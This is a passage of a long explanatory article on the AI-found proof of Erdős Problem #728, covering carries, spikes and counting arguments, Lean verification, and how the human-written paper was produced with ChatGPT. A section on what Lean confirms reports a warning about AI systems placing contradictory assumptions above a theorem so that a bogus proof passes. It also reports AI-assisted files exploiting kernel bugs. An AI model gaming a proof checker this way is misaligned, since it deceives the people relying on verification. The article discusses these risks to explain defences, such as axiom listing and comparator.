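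For example, when m = 22 and k = 10, the numbers from 23 to 32 contain twelve factors of 2: three in 24, one in 26, two in 28, one in 30 and five in 32. The factorial 10! contains eight. That leaves four, which is within the limit of V = 5 set by 32.

The saving is much larger when k is large. In the earlier example with m = 1,000,000 and k = 146, k! cancels all 143 factors of 2 in the product. The limit V is only 7, set by 1,000,064, and doubling 1,000,000 in binary produces exactly seven carries.

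It is now enough to find an m for which

V ≤ the number of carries when m is doubled in base p

for every prime p. Both sides depend on p. This condition is stricter than it has to be, since Lemma 4 only gives an upper limit on the exponent. The triple a = 9, b = 6, n = 12, for instance, has m = 6 and k = 3. Among 7, 8 and 9, the number 8 has three factors of 2, and 6 (110 in binary) doubles with only two carries. The condition fails, yet (9 choose 3) = 84 divides (12 choose 6) = 924, because 3! cancels one of the three factors. The proof can afford to lose triples like this one, since it only has to find some that work.

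### Primes above 2k

Every m satisfies the condition for every prime larger than 2k. The reason is easiest to see in decimal, although 10 is not a prime. Suppose m + 3 = 7,000, which ends in three zeros. Then m = 6,997, whose last three digits are all at least 5, so doubling m produces a carry from each.

The same thing happens in base p. If V is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, some number m + i in the list is a multiple of p^V, so its last V digits are zeros. Subtracting i to get back to m turns the last of these digits into p − i and the others into p − 1. Since i is at most k, and k is less than half of p, all V digits are larger than p/2. Each of them produces a carry when m is doubled, so there are at least V carries, as Lemma 5 states.

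In the first row of the table, the prime 7 is larger than 2k = 4. It divides m + 2 = 7, and the single base-7 digit of m = 5 produces a carry.

The argument breaks down for smaller primes because subtracting i can leave small digits. This causes both failures in the table. For m = 4 and k = 2, the number m + 2 = 6 is 20 in base 3, and subtracting 2 leaves 11, whose digits are too small to carry. For m = 5 and k = 3, the number m + 3 = 8 is 1000 in binary, and subtracting 3 leaves 101, which produces only two carries because its middle digit is 0.

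### Primes up to 2k

For the smaller primes, m has to be chosen with care. Sothanaphan fixes a constant c, takes a large whole number M, sets

k = ⌊c log M⌋,

and looks for a suitable m from M to 2M. Since k is only about c log M, the number of primes up to 2k is tiny compared with the number of candidates for m.

An m can fail for a prime p in two ways. Doubling it may produce too few carries, or one of m + 1, ..., m + k may be a *spike*, a number divisible by an unusually high power of p. A spike can make m fail even when doubling it produces many carries. For example, 1,014 is 1111110110 in binary, so doubling it produces eight carries, close to the maximum of ten for a ten-digit binary number. But if k = 10, the last of the numbers is 1,024 = 2¹⁰, and (1,024 choose 10) contains nine factors of 2, one more than the number of carries.

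The proof controls the carries by counting *large* digits, which are base-p digits that are at least p/2. When a number is doubled, a large digit always produces a carry, whether or not one arrives from the place to its right, so there are at least as many carries as large digits (Lemma 6). There can be more. For example, 5 is written as 12 in base 3, which has one large digit but produces two carries when doubled. Counting only the large digits misses some carries but makes the probabilities simple, because whether a digit is large doesn't depend on its neighbours.

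Half of the possible digits are large in base 2, but only a third are in base 3, where 2 is the only large digit. For any odd prime p, the share is (p − 1)/(2p), which approaches a half as p grows.

The proof inspects only the last L digits of m, where

L = ⌊0.9 log M / log p⌋.

L is roughly nine tenths of the number of digits of M in base p. The first few digits of m are constrained because m has to lie between M and 2M, but the last L digits behave almost as if each were picked at random. Let μ be the expected number of large digits among these L, which is L times the share of possible digit values that are large. The first requirement on m is that it have at least μ/2 large digits.

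The second requirement concerns spikes. Let J be the largest whole number with p^J ≤ k. Among any k consecutive numbers there is always a multiple of p^J, so V is at least J for every m. The proof allows V to be somewhat larger, but less than J + t, where

t = 10 log log M, rounded up.

An m that meets both requirements is *good* for p, provided that μ/2 is at least J + t. In that case

V < J + t ≤ μ/2 ≤ the number of large digits ≤ the number of carries,

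which is the condition that m has to satisfy. Lemma 7 states that μ/2 is at least J + t + 3 for every prime up to 2k once M is large enough, so the comparison holds with 3 to spare.

The reason is that μ/2 grows much faster than J and t as M increases. Even in the bases of the largest primes, which are about 2c log M, M has roughly log M / log log M digits, and μ/2 is about a quarter of the number of digits inspected. Both J and t are at most a constant multiple of log log M. The table gives the numbers for c = 1 and an M just above e^10,000, which has 4,343 decimal digits. In this case, k is 10,000 and t is 93.

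| Prime p | Digits inspected, L | Expected large digits, μ | Required, μ/2 | Spike limit, J + t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12,984 | 6,492 | 3,246 | 106 |
| 3 | 8,192 | 2,731 | 1,365 | 101 |
| 101 | 1,950 | 965 | 483 | 94 |
| 19,997 | 908 | 454 | 227 | 93 |

The last row shows the largest prime p below 2k. Even for this prime, a good m has at least 227 carries, while no number in its list has more than 92 factors of p.

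### Counting the numbers that fail

It remains to show that one m can be good for every prime up to 2k at once. Sothanaphan does this by counting how many numbers from M to 2M fail for each prime and adding up the counts.

Both kinds of failure depend only on the remainder of m after division by a power of p. The proof therefore bounds how often a given remainder occurs. Numbers with the same remainder after division by Q are spaced Q apart, so at most (M + 1)/Q + 2 of the M + 1 numbers in the interval have a given remainder (Lemma 8).

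**Too few carries.** The last L base-p digits of m determine its remainder after division by p^L. Each string of L digits corresponds to exactly one of the p^L possible remainders, so picking a remainder at random is the same as rolling a fair p-sided die L times independently. By the Chernoff inequality (Lemma 10), the probability of getting μ/2 or fewer large digits is at most e^(−μ/8).

The inequality has a short proof. Let X be the number of large digits, and give each string of digits the weight 2^(μ/2 − X). The weight is always positive, and it is at least 1 whenever X is at most μ/2. The average weight is therefore at least as large as the probability in question. To work out the average, let q be the share of large digits, so that μ = qL. Each digit multiplies the weight by ½ with probability q and leaves it alone otherwise, which is a factor of 1 − q/2 on average. Because the digits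 are independent, these averages multiply, and the average weight is

2^(μ/2) · (1 − q/2)^L.

Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), this is at most 2^(μ/2) · e^(−μ/2), or about e^(−0.153μ). That is smaller than e^(−μ/8).

At most p^L · e^(−μ/8) remainders are therefore bad. Each occurs at most (M + 1)/p^L + 2 times in the interval, so the number of m with too few carries is at most

(M + 1) e^(−μ/8) + 2p^L.

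This is Lemma 11. The second term arises because the remainders don't fit evenly at the ends of the interval. The proof uses only nine tenths of the digits so that p^L is at most M^0.9, which is negligible compared with M.

**Spikes.** If V is at least J + t, then p^(J + t) divides m + i for some i from 1 to k. For each i, this fixes the remainder of m after division by p^(J + t), so at most (M + 1)/p^(J + t) + 2 values of m qualify. There are k choices of i, and k is less than p^(J + 1). The number of m with a spike is therefore at most

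(M + 1) p^(1 − t) + 2k,

which is Lemma 12. Allowing t extra factors of p makes spikes rarer by a factor of about p^t.

**All the primes together.** There are fewer than 2k primes up to 2k. Adding the two limits over all of them gives at most

- (M + 1) · 2k · e^(−μ/8) + 4k · M^0.9 numbers with too few carries, where μ is now the smallest of the expected counts
- (M + 1) · 2k · 2^(1 − t) + 4k² numbers with a spike.

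Every term becomes negligible compared with M as M grows. The factor k is only about c log M, while e^(μ/8) eventually exceeds any fixed power of log M. The choice of t makes 2^t at least the 6.9th power of log M, which is also much larger than k. The multiplier 10 in the definition of t is larger than necessary, since any constant above 1.45 would make spikes rare enough in this estimate.

So for large M, fewer than M + 1 of the whole numbers from M to 2M fail for at least one prime up to 2k (Lemma 13). Since that range contains M + 1 numbers, at least one of them is good for all these primes (Lemma 14). Sothanaphan's abstract calls such numbers "carry-rich" and "spike-free". For M just above e^10,000, the limits are so small that fewer than one number in 10²⁰ fails.

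Adding up the failures deals with all the small primes at once, and it requires no knowledge of how the digits of m in base 3 relate to its digits in base 5. If the same m fails for several primes, the sum counts it several times, so the sum can only overestimate how many m fail.

### From one good number to infinitely many triples

If c lies between the constants C₁ and C₂ in Theorem 1, then for any large M there is an m that satisfies the condition on V for the primes up to 2k. Lemma 5 covers every larger prime. So (m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m), and the triple a = m + k, b = m, n = 2m satisfies the factorial divisibility.

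The gap a + b − n equals k, which is c log M rounded down. The theorem bounds the gap in terms of log n, not log M. Since m lies between M and 2M, n lies between 2M and 4M, so log n exceeds log M by at most log 4, or about 1.39. As M grows, k / log n therefore approaches c, and it lies between C₁ and C₂ once M is large enough.

The bounds involving ε hold once n is large, because a and b are close to n/2. Repeating the argument, each time with an M larger than any m found so far, gives infinitely many triples.

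### Why the proof names no triple

The argument is *asymptotic*, meaning it works once M is large enough. Sothanaphan doesn't calculate how large. It fails for M = 1,000,000 and c = 1, where the proof would use 17 binary digits and require only 4.25 of them to be large, while J + t + 3 is 33. A number of that size has at most 21 binary digits, so it couldn't produce 33 carries.

The formulas in Lemma 7 allow an estimate of the threshold. With c = 1, the inequality holds once log M reaches about 3,336, so M needs at least about 1,450 decimal digits. Primes just below 2k are the tightest case, because numbers have the fewest digits in those bases. Raising c to 1,000 only roughly doubles the requirement, to about 2,900 digits.

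At 1,450 digits the rest of the counting works easily, and fewer than one number in 100,000 fails. A random m of that size would almost certainly give an explicit triple. A computer could confirm the choice by counting carries and looking for spikes for each prime up to 6,672, without writing out the factorials.

The threshold is also a poor guide to where examples begin. The triple a = 9, b = 6, n = 12 already has a gap of more than 1.2 log n. The 1,450 digits result mostly from convenient choices, such as the 10 in the definition of t. Sothanaphan had no reason to choose more carefully, since the theorem only requires infinitely many examples.

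### How difficult is the proof?

The proof uses only undergraduate number theory and probability. Legendre's formula and Kummer's theorem date from the nineteenth century, the Chernoff inequality is a textbook result, and adding up the sizes of bad sets is among the most common techniques in combinatorics. Pomerance used similar tools in his 2015 article and described its results as "not particularly deep". Tao grouped the solution of #728 with other recent cases of AI applying existing methods to Erdős problems.

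The main work is combining the tools. The proof has to allow enough extra factors of p that spikes are rare for all primes up to 2k, but few enough that the carries can match them, while k and the set of primes both grow with M. These requirements leave a lot of room between them, so crude estimates are enough, even for the much larger gaps that Tao pointed out.

Some closely related questions are much harder. Pomerance discusses one from Ron Graham, an author of the 1975 paper, who offered $1,000 for settling whether there are infinitely many n for which (2n choose n) has no factor in common with 105, or 3 · 5 · 7. By Kummer's theorem, doubling such an n must produce no carries in bases 3, 5 and 7. Numbers like that are rare in each base, so a proof would have to show that three rare events occur together infinitely often. Erdős and his colleagues proved the corresponding result for any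 two odd primes, but as of 2015 nobody had done it for three. For #728, the desired event is nearly certain in each base, and a proof only needs to show that the exceptions together don't rule out every n.

Problem #731, which concerns the smallest number that doesn't divide (2n choose n), is harder for a similar reason. In *A Resolution of Erdős Problem 731 under Dyadic Regularity*, Li (2026) describes Kummer's theorem and digit counting as classical parts of the argument. The new part is an estimate of how digit patterns in many prime bases vary together, and no step in the proof of #728 is comparably difficult. Li needed this estimate to show that primes with no carries turn up as often as expected, because adding up bad sets can only show that they don't turn up too often.

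The proof's simplicity doesn't mean it was obvious beforehand. According to The Decoder, Tao warned that a problem may stay open for 50 years because hardly anyone has tried it. This proof is short and uses tools that were available in 1975, which fits that explanation better than it fits a long history of failed attempts.

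## What does the Lean check guarantee, and what does it leave to people?

Lean accepted the proof of #728 on 6 January 2026, six days before Sothanaphan posted a version in ordinary mathematical prose. Lean's acceptance is very strong evidence that the theorem in the Lean file is true. It doesn't show that the theorem is the one Erdős asked about, or that the argument in the paper matches the one in the file.

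### How Aristotle builds a Lean proof

In *Aristotle* (2025), the Harmonic Team describes the system as it stood three months before the work on #728. By then it had achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by producing machine-checked proofs for five of the six problems.

A Lean user can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, and Lean will accept the step provisionally. Aristotle's search program takes a file with such gaps and tries to fill them. Each gap is a *goal*, a statement that still needs a proof, and a tactic may split one goal into several. For example, to prove a statement for every prime, the program might split the goal into one for p = 2 and another for odd primes.

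One successful tactic is enough to prove a goal, but a tactic succeeds only if the program can prove every new goal the tactic creates. The program therefore picks the tactic that looks most promising, then works first on the hardest of the resulting goals. If it can't prove that one, time spent on the easier ones would be wasted.

The program can also try to prove the negation of a goal. If it succeeds, the goal is false and the program abandons that branch. This is useful because many of the goals come from a language model, which can easily propose a false lemma.

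The model breaks an informal proof into lemmas, which the search program tries to prove before the main theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the model receives the list again, with each lemma marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved lemmas and proposes new ones. For large efforts, Harmonic's team also retrains the system between rounds on its own attempts at the problem.

This process can repair a mistake. Suppose, as an invented example, that an informal argument for #728 claimed that any k consecutive whole numbers contain at most ⌊k/p⌋ multiples of p. This is false for k = 3 and p = 2, because 2, 3 and 4 include two even numbers and ⌊3/2⌋ is 1. The search program could use this counterexample to disprove the claim. In the next round, the model could raise the limit to ⌊k/p⌋ + 1, which makes the claim true, and the search program could test whether the rest of the argument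 still works.

### What Aristotle repaired

There seems to be no public description of the real errors Aristotle repaired in #728. The Decoder calls them minor and gives no details, and Sothanaphan's history of the proof doesn't mention them. The Decoder mentions them only for the first argument, so it isn't clear whether the second needed repairs too.

A later case is much better documented. In March 2026, van Doorn, Li and Tang solved Problem #650 with GPT-5.4 Pro and Aristotle (*Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples*). The problem is to find how many of m whole numbers one can always match with different multiples in an interval twice as long as the largest number. The answer is 2√m, rounded up, for every m ≥ 4.

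The proof assigns each number two of its own multiples, one from each half of the interval. The counting works only if no two numbers have the same pair.

This can go wrong with the numbers 3, 6 and 15 and the interval from 0 to 30. The proof reserves the midpoint, 15, for the number 15. The multiples of 6 nearest the midpoint are 12 and 18. With 15 reserved, these are also the nearest multiples of 3, so 3 and 6 would share a pair. The published proof avoids this with a rule that moves 3 outwards to 9 and 21.

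ChatGPT's draft used an assignment that allowed two numbers to share a pair. Van Doorn and colleagues noticed this error only after Aristotle had finished a Lean proof of the theorem. They found this "worrying, but also confusing". When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty assignment with one that worked, which they use in their paper.

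Training gives Aristotle some tendency to follow an informal proof. When the training data included one, Harmonic's team used an automated judge to discard Lean proofs that departed from it. But Lean doesn't check whether the two proofs match, because the informal proof isn't part of its input.

GPT-5.2 Pro's argument for #728 could therefore contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, even though the Lean proof is correct. Such a mistake wouldn't affect the paper, since Sothanaphan worked from the Lean file, but it would matter to anyone who wants to know how much of the proof came from GPT-5.2 Pro and how much from Aristotle. To find out, someone would have to compare the informal argument with the first Lean proof based on it, which Alexeev later simplified.

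### What Lean confirms

Lean checks proofs with a small core program called the *kernel*. The kernel confirms that the theorem, as written, follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and the libraries it uses. An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof.

Someone could add the solution of #728 to a Lean file as an axiom and then "prove" the theorem in one line, and Lean's editor would still show its usual check marks. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, therefore recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

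Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on. A normal proof needs at most three, all part of Lean's standard logic. One makes equivalent statements equal, another allows a choice from any nonempty collection, and the third allows related objects to be grouped together and treated as equal. If any step of the proof is left unproved, the list also contains `sorryAx`.

Harmonic's team counts a problem as solved only when the proof has no gaps and no unsound axioms, so a hidden gap in the proof of #728 is unlikely. Anyone with Alexeev's file can run the command to check.

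The list of axioms doesn't show every assumption a proof relies on. A week before Barreto announced his first proof, Jason Rute warned in the Lean community's chat about AI systems that place contradictory assumptions above a theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a file that begins by assuming some whole number is both even and odd can prove both #728 and its negation. Lean treats this assumption as part of the theorem, not as an axiom, so a reader has to examine the full statement to find it.

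The manual recommends a tool called comparator for checking untrusted proofs, including unreviewed AI proofs. Someone first writes a trusted file that contains only the statement to prove. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof has exactly the same statement and definitions, and uses only permitted axioms. It can also run the proof through several independently written kernels. People still have to make sure that the trusted statement is the right one.

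Lean itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. According to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the file was AI-assisted, had no gaps, and exploited a bug in the kernel. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that the exploit could work even with comparator. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) reports that the developers had fixed another kernel bug a few days earlier, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

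Problems can also arise outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that received Lean's check marks because of a bug in a function that cuts up text.

Alexeev's file is in a folder for Lean 4.24.0, which predates all of these fixes, but this is little reason to doubt the result. The release notes describe both kernel bugs as ways for malicious programs to deceive Lean, and a proof about factorials doesn't need to cut up text. The mathematics is also simple enough for people to check in the paper without Lean.

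### The formal statement of #728

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection states the problem in one line of Lean. The table breaks that line into parts. The last six rows are conditions that a, b and n must all satisfy.

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `True ↔` | The answer is yes, meaning that the rest of the statement is true |
| `∀ᶠ ε in nhdsWithin 0 (Set.Ioi 0)` | For every positive ε below some fixed limit |
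| `∀ C > 0, ∀ C' > C` | For every positive C and every larger C′ |
| `∃ a b n` | There are whole numbers a, b and n |
| `0 < n` | n is positive |
| `ε * n < a` | a is greater than εn |
| `ε * n < b` | b is greater than εn |
| `a.factorial * b.factorial ∣ n.factorial * (a + b - n).factorial` | a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)! |
| `a + b > n + C * Real.log n` | The gap is greater than C log n |
| `a + b < n + C' * Real.log n` | The gap is less than C′ log n |

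Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If a + b were smaller than n, Lean would treat (a + b − n)! as 0!, which is 1, and the statement would include cases that make no sense in the original problem. The condition on C prevents this by making a + b greater than n.

Without the last row, a = b = n = 1 would satisfy every remaining condition for any C and any ε below 1, and Lean would accept this as a complete proof. The gap would be 1, which is greater than C log 1 = 0. The last row rules out n = 1, because the gap would have to be both greater than 0 and less than 0.

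Google DeepMind's page also has an English version of the problem, which requires C and C′ to be positive but omits the Lean version's condition that C′ be larger than C. If C′ were smaller, no gap could be both above C log n and below C′ log n, so the Lean version is correct. The error is harmless, but Lean couldn't have detected it because it doesn't check the English.

People have to judge whether the Lean statement expresses Erdős's question. Barreto's first proof had also passed Lean, but the forum counted it as only a partial result. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this type of failure "a valid but wrong theorem" in *LeanMarathon*. In their system for formalizing research papers, a separate AI agent compares each Lean statement with the intended theorem before proving begins. The agent can report a mismatch but can't edit the file.

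Even so, Zhang and colleagues' system needs researchers to supply the intended theorems. For #728, there was no statement of the intended theorem until the forum worked out what Erdős probably meant.

### From one triple to infinitely many

The formal statement requires only one triple for each pair C and C′, while Theorem 1 gives infinitely many. Theorem 1 still follows from the formal statement, which covers every window between two constants, however narrow.

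For C = 1 and C′ = 2, the window from 1 to 2 can be split into infinitely many smaller windows: 1 to 1.5, 1.5 to 1.75, 1.75 to 1.875, and so on. The formal statement provides a triple for each smaller window. If the triple's gap is k, then k / log n lies strictly inside that window, so triples from different windows are different. This gives infinitely many triples, each with a gap between log n and 2 log n. The same method works for any C and C′.

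The triples also include arbitrarily large n, because there are infinitely many triples and the upper limit on a + b allows only finitely many choices of a and b for each n.

This argument relies on the formal statement introducing ε before C and C′, so that one value of ε works for every small window. If C and C′ came first, each window could have its own limit on ε, and those limits might shrink towards zero. A fixed ε might then work for only finitely many of the windows.

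Theorem 1 also allows any ε below 1/2, whereas the formal statement requires only that sufficiently small values work. The main theorem in Alexeev's file is named `erdos_728_fc`, and "fc" probably stands for Formal Conjectures. If its statement matches the one in that collection, Theorem 1 is slightly stronger than the theorem that Lean checked.

The extra strength is easy to justify by hand from the proof's construction, because its triples have a and b close to n/2. The formal statement alone doesn't imply it.

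### Matching the paper to the Lean file

Sothanaphan's table of lemmas lists fourteen pairs connecting the paper to Alexeev's file, `Erdos728b.lean`. The connection is looser than the table might suggest, as these examples show.

| In the paper | In the Lean file |
|---|---|
| Lemma 3, Kummer's theorem | `padicValNat_choose`, a result from Lean's library |
| Lemma 4, the limit on what remains after dividing by k! | Part of the proof of `lemma_small_primes_good` |
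| Lemma 8, how often a remainder can occur | `lemma_residue_interval` |
| Lemma 13, that the unsuitable numbers are too few to fill the interval | Part of the proof of `lemma_good_m_exists_any_c` |
| Lemma 14, that a suitable number exists | `lemma_good_m_exists_any_c` |

Only some of the paper's lemmas, such as Lemma 8, have a single Lean lemma of their own. Others correspond to several Lean lemmas or to part of a longer proof. To check the entry for Lemma 4, for example, a reader has to find the right steps in `lemma_small_primes_good`.

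Lemma 9 is the clearest sign that the two proofs differ in their details. It restates Lemma 8 in terms of proportions. Let S be a set of possible remainders after division by Q, and let |S| be the size of the set. When Q is at most M^0.9, the share of numbers from M to 2M with a remainder in S is at most

|S|/Q + 2/M^0.1.

The first term is the share expected if remainders were evenly spread, and the second bounds the error. The Lean proof uses this version, while the paper counts the numbers directly with Lemma 8. Both methods are valid, but the later calculations differ slightly.

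Sothanaphan said on the forum that this matching was the paper's weakest point, because he doesn't know Lean. He had extracted the readable proof from the file with ChatGPT's help, so he presumably relied on ChatGPT for the matching too. Someone who knows Lean could check the table by comparing each lemma's assumptions and conclusion with those of its counterpart.

A wrong entry in the table wouldn't undermine either proof, because Lean checked the file without the table and the paper's argument doesn't depend on it. A mistake in the paper's own reasoning would be more serious, because readers might overlook it if they assumed that Lean had checked the prose. Readers therefore need to check the paper's proof line by line, as they would any other.

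## How was the paper written, and what did its human author do?

Sothanaphan wrote the paper because few people could judge the proof from Alexeev's Lean file. The solution to #728 looked like a milestone, so mathematicians wanted to know how complex and original its proof was. Sothanaphan notes that a formal proof increases confidence that the result is correct but "may not be readily digestible". He used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to extract a readable proof from the file.

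The first version took at most six days, since Alexeev produced his file on 6 January and the paper went up on 12 January. Sothanaphan went through many drafts with ChatGPT, added related literature and rewrote parts of the text himself. He says ChatGPT wrote "a large fraction of the words". He also says he checked everything by hand, about as carefully as he would check his own paper before submitting it to a journal, and he invites corrections.

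He links to the ChatGPT conversation, but it doesn't contain the published text because he made his last rewrites alone. The paper doesn't mark which sentences are his, but a patient reader could find many of them by comparing the paper with the drafts.

The people who operated the AI systems had their own write-up, a PDF also written by AI, and Sothanaphan had an earlier, half-finished version.

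### From code to prose

Besides the formal logic, the Lean file gave ChatGPT descriptive lemma names, such as `lemma_forced_carries_smallp`, `lemma_bad_carries_bound` and `lemma_spike_count_bound`, which show much of the proof's plan. These names also suggest that the word "spike" came from one of the AI systems that produced the proof, and that Sothanaphan kept it.

But the way the file divides the proof into lemmas doesn't always suit a reader. For example, the cancellation by k!, on which the whole proof depends, is only a step inside a longer Lean lemma about small primes, while in the paper it is Lemma 4, with its own proof. It deserves that prominence, because when forum participants asked Pomerance about the proof, he replied that his own method should give a similar result with one more lemma, which was identical to Lemma 4.

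The introduction also contains a restatement of the problem that the proof never uses. If N stands for a + b, then #728 asks for large k such that

(N choose k) divides (N choose a).

For a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, the gap k is 2 and N is 12. The two binomial coefficients are 66 and 792, and the second is 12 times the first. This version turns a question about four factorials into one about two entries in the same row of Pascal's triangle, though nobody needs it to verify the theorem.

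### What ChatGPT did badly

Sothanaphan wrote on the forum that the proofs in ChatGPT's drafts repeatedly had too much detail and that he could improve them by deleting things. This may be partly because ChatGPT was working from a Lean proof, and Lean requires a proof of every step.

Sothanaphan's proof of Lemma 7, which compares carries with spikes for large M, leaves out much of the detail in the Lean file. The Lean proof uses two named lemmas and several auxiliary estimates, while the paper only compares how fast the two sides grow. A number theorist can easily fill in the rest. The proofs of Lemmas 1 and 2 are even shorter and amount to the word "immediate".

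ChatGPT's commentary was a bigger problem. It tended to miss what mattered about a step, and Sothanaphan often had to replace it.

A sentence in the January introduction has this fault, although it isn't clear which of them wrote it. According to that sentence, the number of factors of p in k! grows with k, and so can "dominate sporadic p-adic contributions", meaning the spikes, from the numbers m + 1, ..., m + k. But k! cancels only the factors of p that any run of k consecutive numbers would have, and the carries have to make up for the extra factors from the spikes.

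The earlier example with m = 22 and k = 10 shows the difference. 10! contains more factors of 2 than the spike, 32, and the sentence, read literally, suggests that this is enough. But four factors of 2 in the product remain after division by 10!, and doubling 22 in binary produces only three carries, so (32 choose 10) doesn't divide (44 choose 22). A later remark in the paper gives the better explanation, that the factors in k! cancel the main part of those in the product.

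Sothanaphan also found that ChatGPT's descriptions of the literature were slightly inaccurate. The January text has at least one such slip, though again it is not known who wrote it. The text describes *Aufgabe 557*, Erdős's problem from the 1960s about when a! b! divides n! without the extra factor k!, as "the case k = 0".

In this paper, though, k is the gap a + b − n. If k were 0, a + b would equal n and n!/(a! b!) would be an ordinary binomial coefficient, so a! b! would always divide n!. Erdős wanted to know how far a + b can exceed n. For instance, 7! · 5! divides 10! with quotient 6, and the gap is 2. The sentence should have said that the older problem leaves out the factor k!, whatever the gap.

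The last fault makes the others harder to deal with, because ChatGPT's drafts look good at a glance and their errors don't stand out. A clumsy sentence in a person's draft often marks a place where the writer was unsure, but a model can write just as smoothly where it is wrong.

For example, Sothanaphan defines m as bad for a prime p if *fewer than* μ/2 of the digits inspected are large. He then collects all the remainders with μ/2 *or fewer* large digits. According to the text, the bad numbers are "exactly" those with a remainder in the collection. This is false when the number of large digits equals μ/2. For p = 2 and M just above e^10,000, μ/2 is 3,246. A number with 3,246 ones among its last 12,984 binary digits isn't bad, but its remainder is in the collection.

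The mistake is harmless because it can only make the estimate of bad numbers too high, and the proof needs an upper limit. The other two mistakes don't affect the theorem either. Papers written entirely by people contain many such mistakes. Still, the author missed all three while checking by hand, despite knowing that ChatGPT's errors were easy to overlook.

### What ChatGPT added later

ChatGPT had a larger role in some of the later additions. It wrote part of the code for the plots and drafted the appendix on sharper constants, which Sothanaphan edited and checked. He links to two further conversations, one in which the result was worked out and another about whether the constants could be improved.

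For that appendix, ChatGPT had no Lean proof to translate. Sothanaphan writes that the sharper constants depend on "one key new idea" from the conversation, but he doesn't say whether he or ChatGPT thought of it. He gives a proof that one of the two constants is the best possible, but only a heuristic argument for the other.

The paper contains more mathematics than the AI systems' proof of #728, and some of the additional ideas came from people. Tao had pointed out that the method works for much larger gaps than those in the original theorem, and the general theorem in the second appendix covers gaps of that size. The AI systems had already finished their proof, so this doesn't make the solution of #728 any less autonomous.

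### Tao on rewriting papers

Tao wrote a series of five posts about #728 in January 2026. In the first, he called the solution a milestone, then said that the speed at which people could now write and rewrite explanations of a proof with AI was "more interesting than the solution itself".

According to The Decoder's summary of Tao's comments, several forum participants used different AI tools to put the Lean proof of #728 into ordinary language, fill in gaps and connect it with earlier research. Tao found the resulting text "still somewhat clunky and 'AI' in feel", though good enough for a reader to follow the main ideas. After a few more rounds of revision, he thought it was "within ballpark of an acceptable standard for a research paper."

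In the fifth post, Tao contrasted this with how mathematicians usually work. Writing even one readable manuscript takes a long time, so when referees ask for changes, authors tend to make local ones, such as a new proof of a single lemma. They avoid reorganizing the whole paper because it is laborious and can easily introduce errors.

Tao expected AI to make large revisions much easier, even for someone who hadn't found the original argument. A model could rewrite the text, and a proof assistant could check the mathematics. Readers could then produce their own versions with as much rigour and detail as they wanted. He imagined one official paper, written to the highest standard, accompanied by many looser versions written by AI.

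Tao still preferred people to write the most essential parts of the official paper, though he could see a case for leaving routine proofs to a mixture of AI-generated text and Lean code. Sothanaphan's paper has become the nearest thing to an official account of #728, and Tao referred readers to it for a full summary in a note he added on 5 March. It is hard to tell whether the paper meets Tao's standard, because ChatGPT wrote much of it and Sothanaphan doesn't say how much of the most essential parts ChatGPT wrote.

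The paper's history supports what Tao says about speed. Within about a week of posting it, Sothanaphan had added a comparison with Pomerance's note and, most likely, the plots and the sharper constants. These were mostly additions to a finished text, and the large-scale rewriting Tao had in mind seems to have happened earlier, in the drafts with ChatGPT.

Checking the rewritten text is harder than Tao's description suggests. Someone would have to formalize each new version, and Sothanaphan doesn't report doing this for the finished paper. Aristotle could attempt the formalization, but if it repaired a faulty step, as it did for Problem #650, the fault would remain in the English text.

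Tao warned, on the wiki where he tracks AI work on Erdős problems, that AI-generated solutions may lack the context and connections with other mathematics that human authors normally supply. The solution to #728 lacked these at first because it was a Lean file, which contains only what the proof needs.

In the paper's second section, Sothanaphan provides some of the missing context by comparing the proof with recent work by Croot, Mousavi and Schmidt, and by Bloom and Croot. The proof of #728 needs numbers that produce many carries when doubled, whereas these mathematicians looked for "carry-poor" numbers, which produce few carries in several bases at once. Bloom and Croot, for example, showed that if the bases are large enough and share no factors, infinitely many numbers have digits that are nearly all at most half the base, in every one of the bases. They were working towards Graham's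 question about 3, 5 and 7, for which carries are an obstacle.

This comparison helps explain why #728 was the easier problem. People did much of the work behind the section. KoishiChan searched the literature, Tao found additional papers, and Sothanaphan had to correct ChatGPT's account of their contents.

### Who gets the credit?

Sothanaphan is the paper's sole author, but he didn't find its main proof, and ChatGPT wrote most of the text. He credits the proof carefully, calling it "Aristotle's Lean proof" in the title and naming GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle and Barreto in the abstract. He mentions ChatGPT's writing less prominently, in the appendices but not in the abstract or the acknowledgements, where he thanks eight forum participants. He credits the Lean file to Alexeev in the references, although Aristotle produced it.

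Leaving ChatGPT off the list of authors was normal practice. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics. The committee rules out AI tools as authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper. Sothanaphan took responsibility for this one. Under the rule, readers know who is responsible for a paper's mistakes, but they can no longer assume that the same person had the ideas.

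The post also argues that someone who uses a publicly released model needn't list its maker as a co-author. This would apply to both Barreto's use of GPT-5.2 Pro and Sothanaphan's use of ChatGPT.

By contrast, OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its May 2026 paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Computational Complexity had at first named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result, and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. By the same reasoning, much of the credit for #728 would go to the staff of OpenAI and Harmonic, and less to Barreto.

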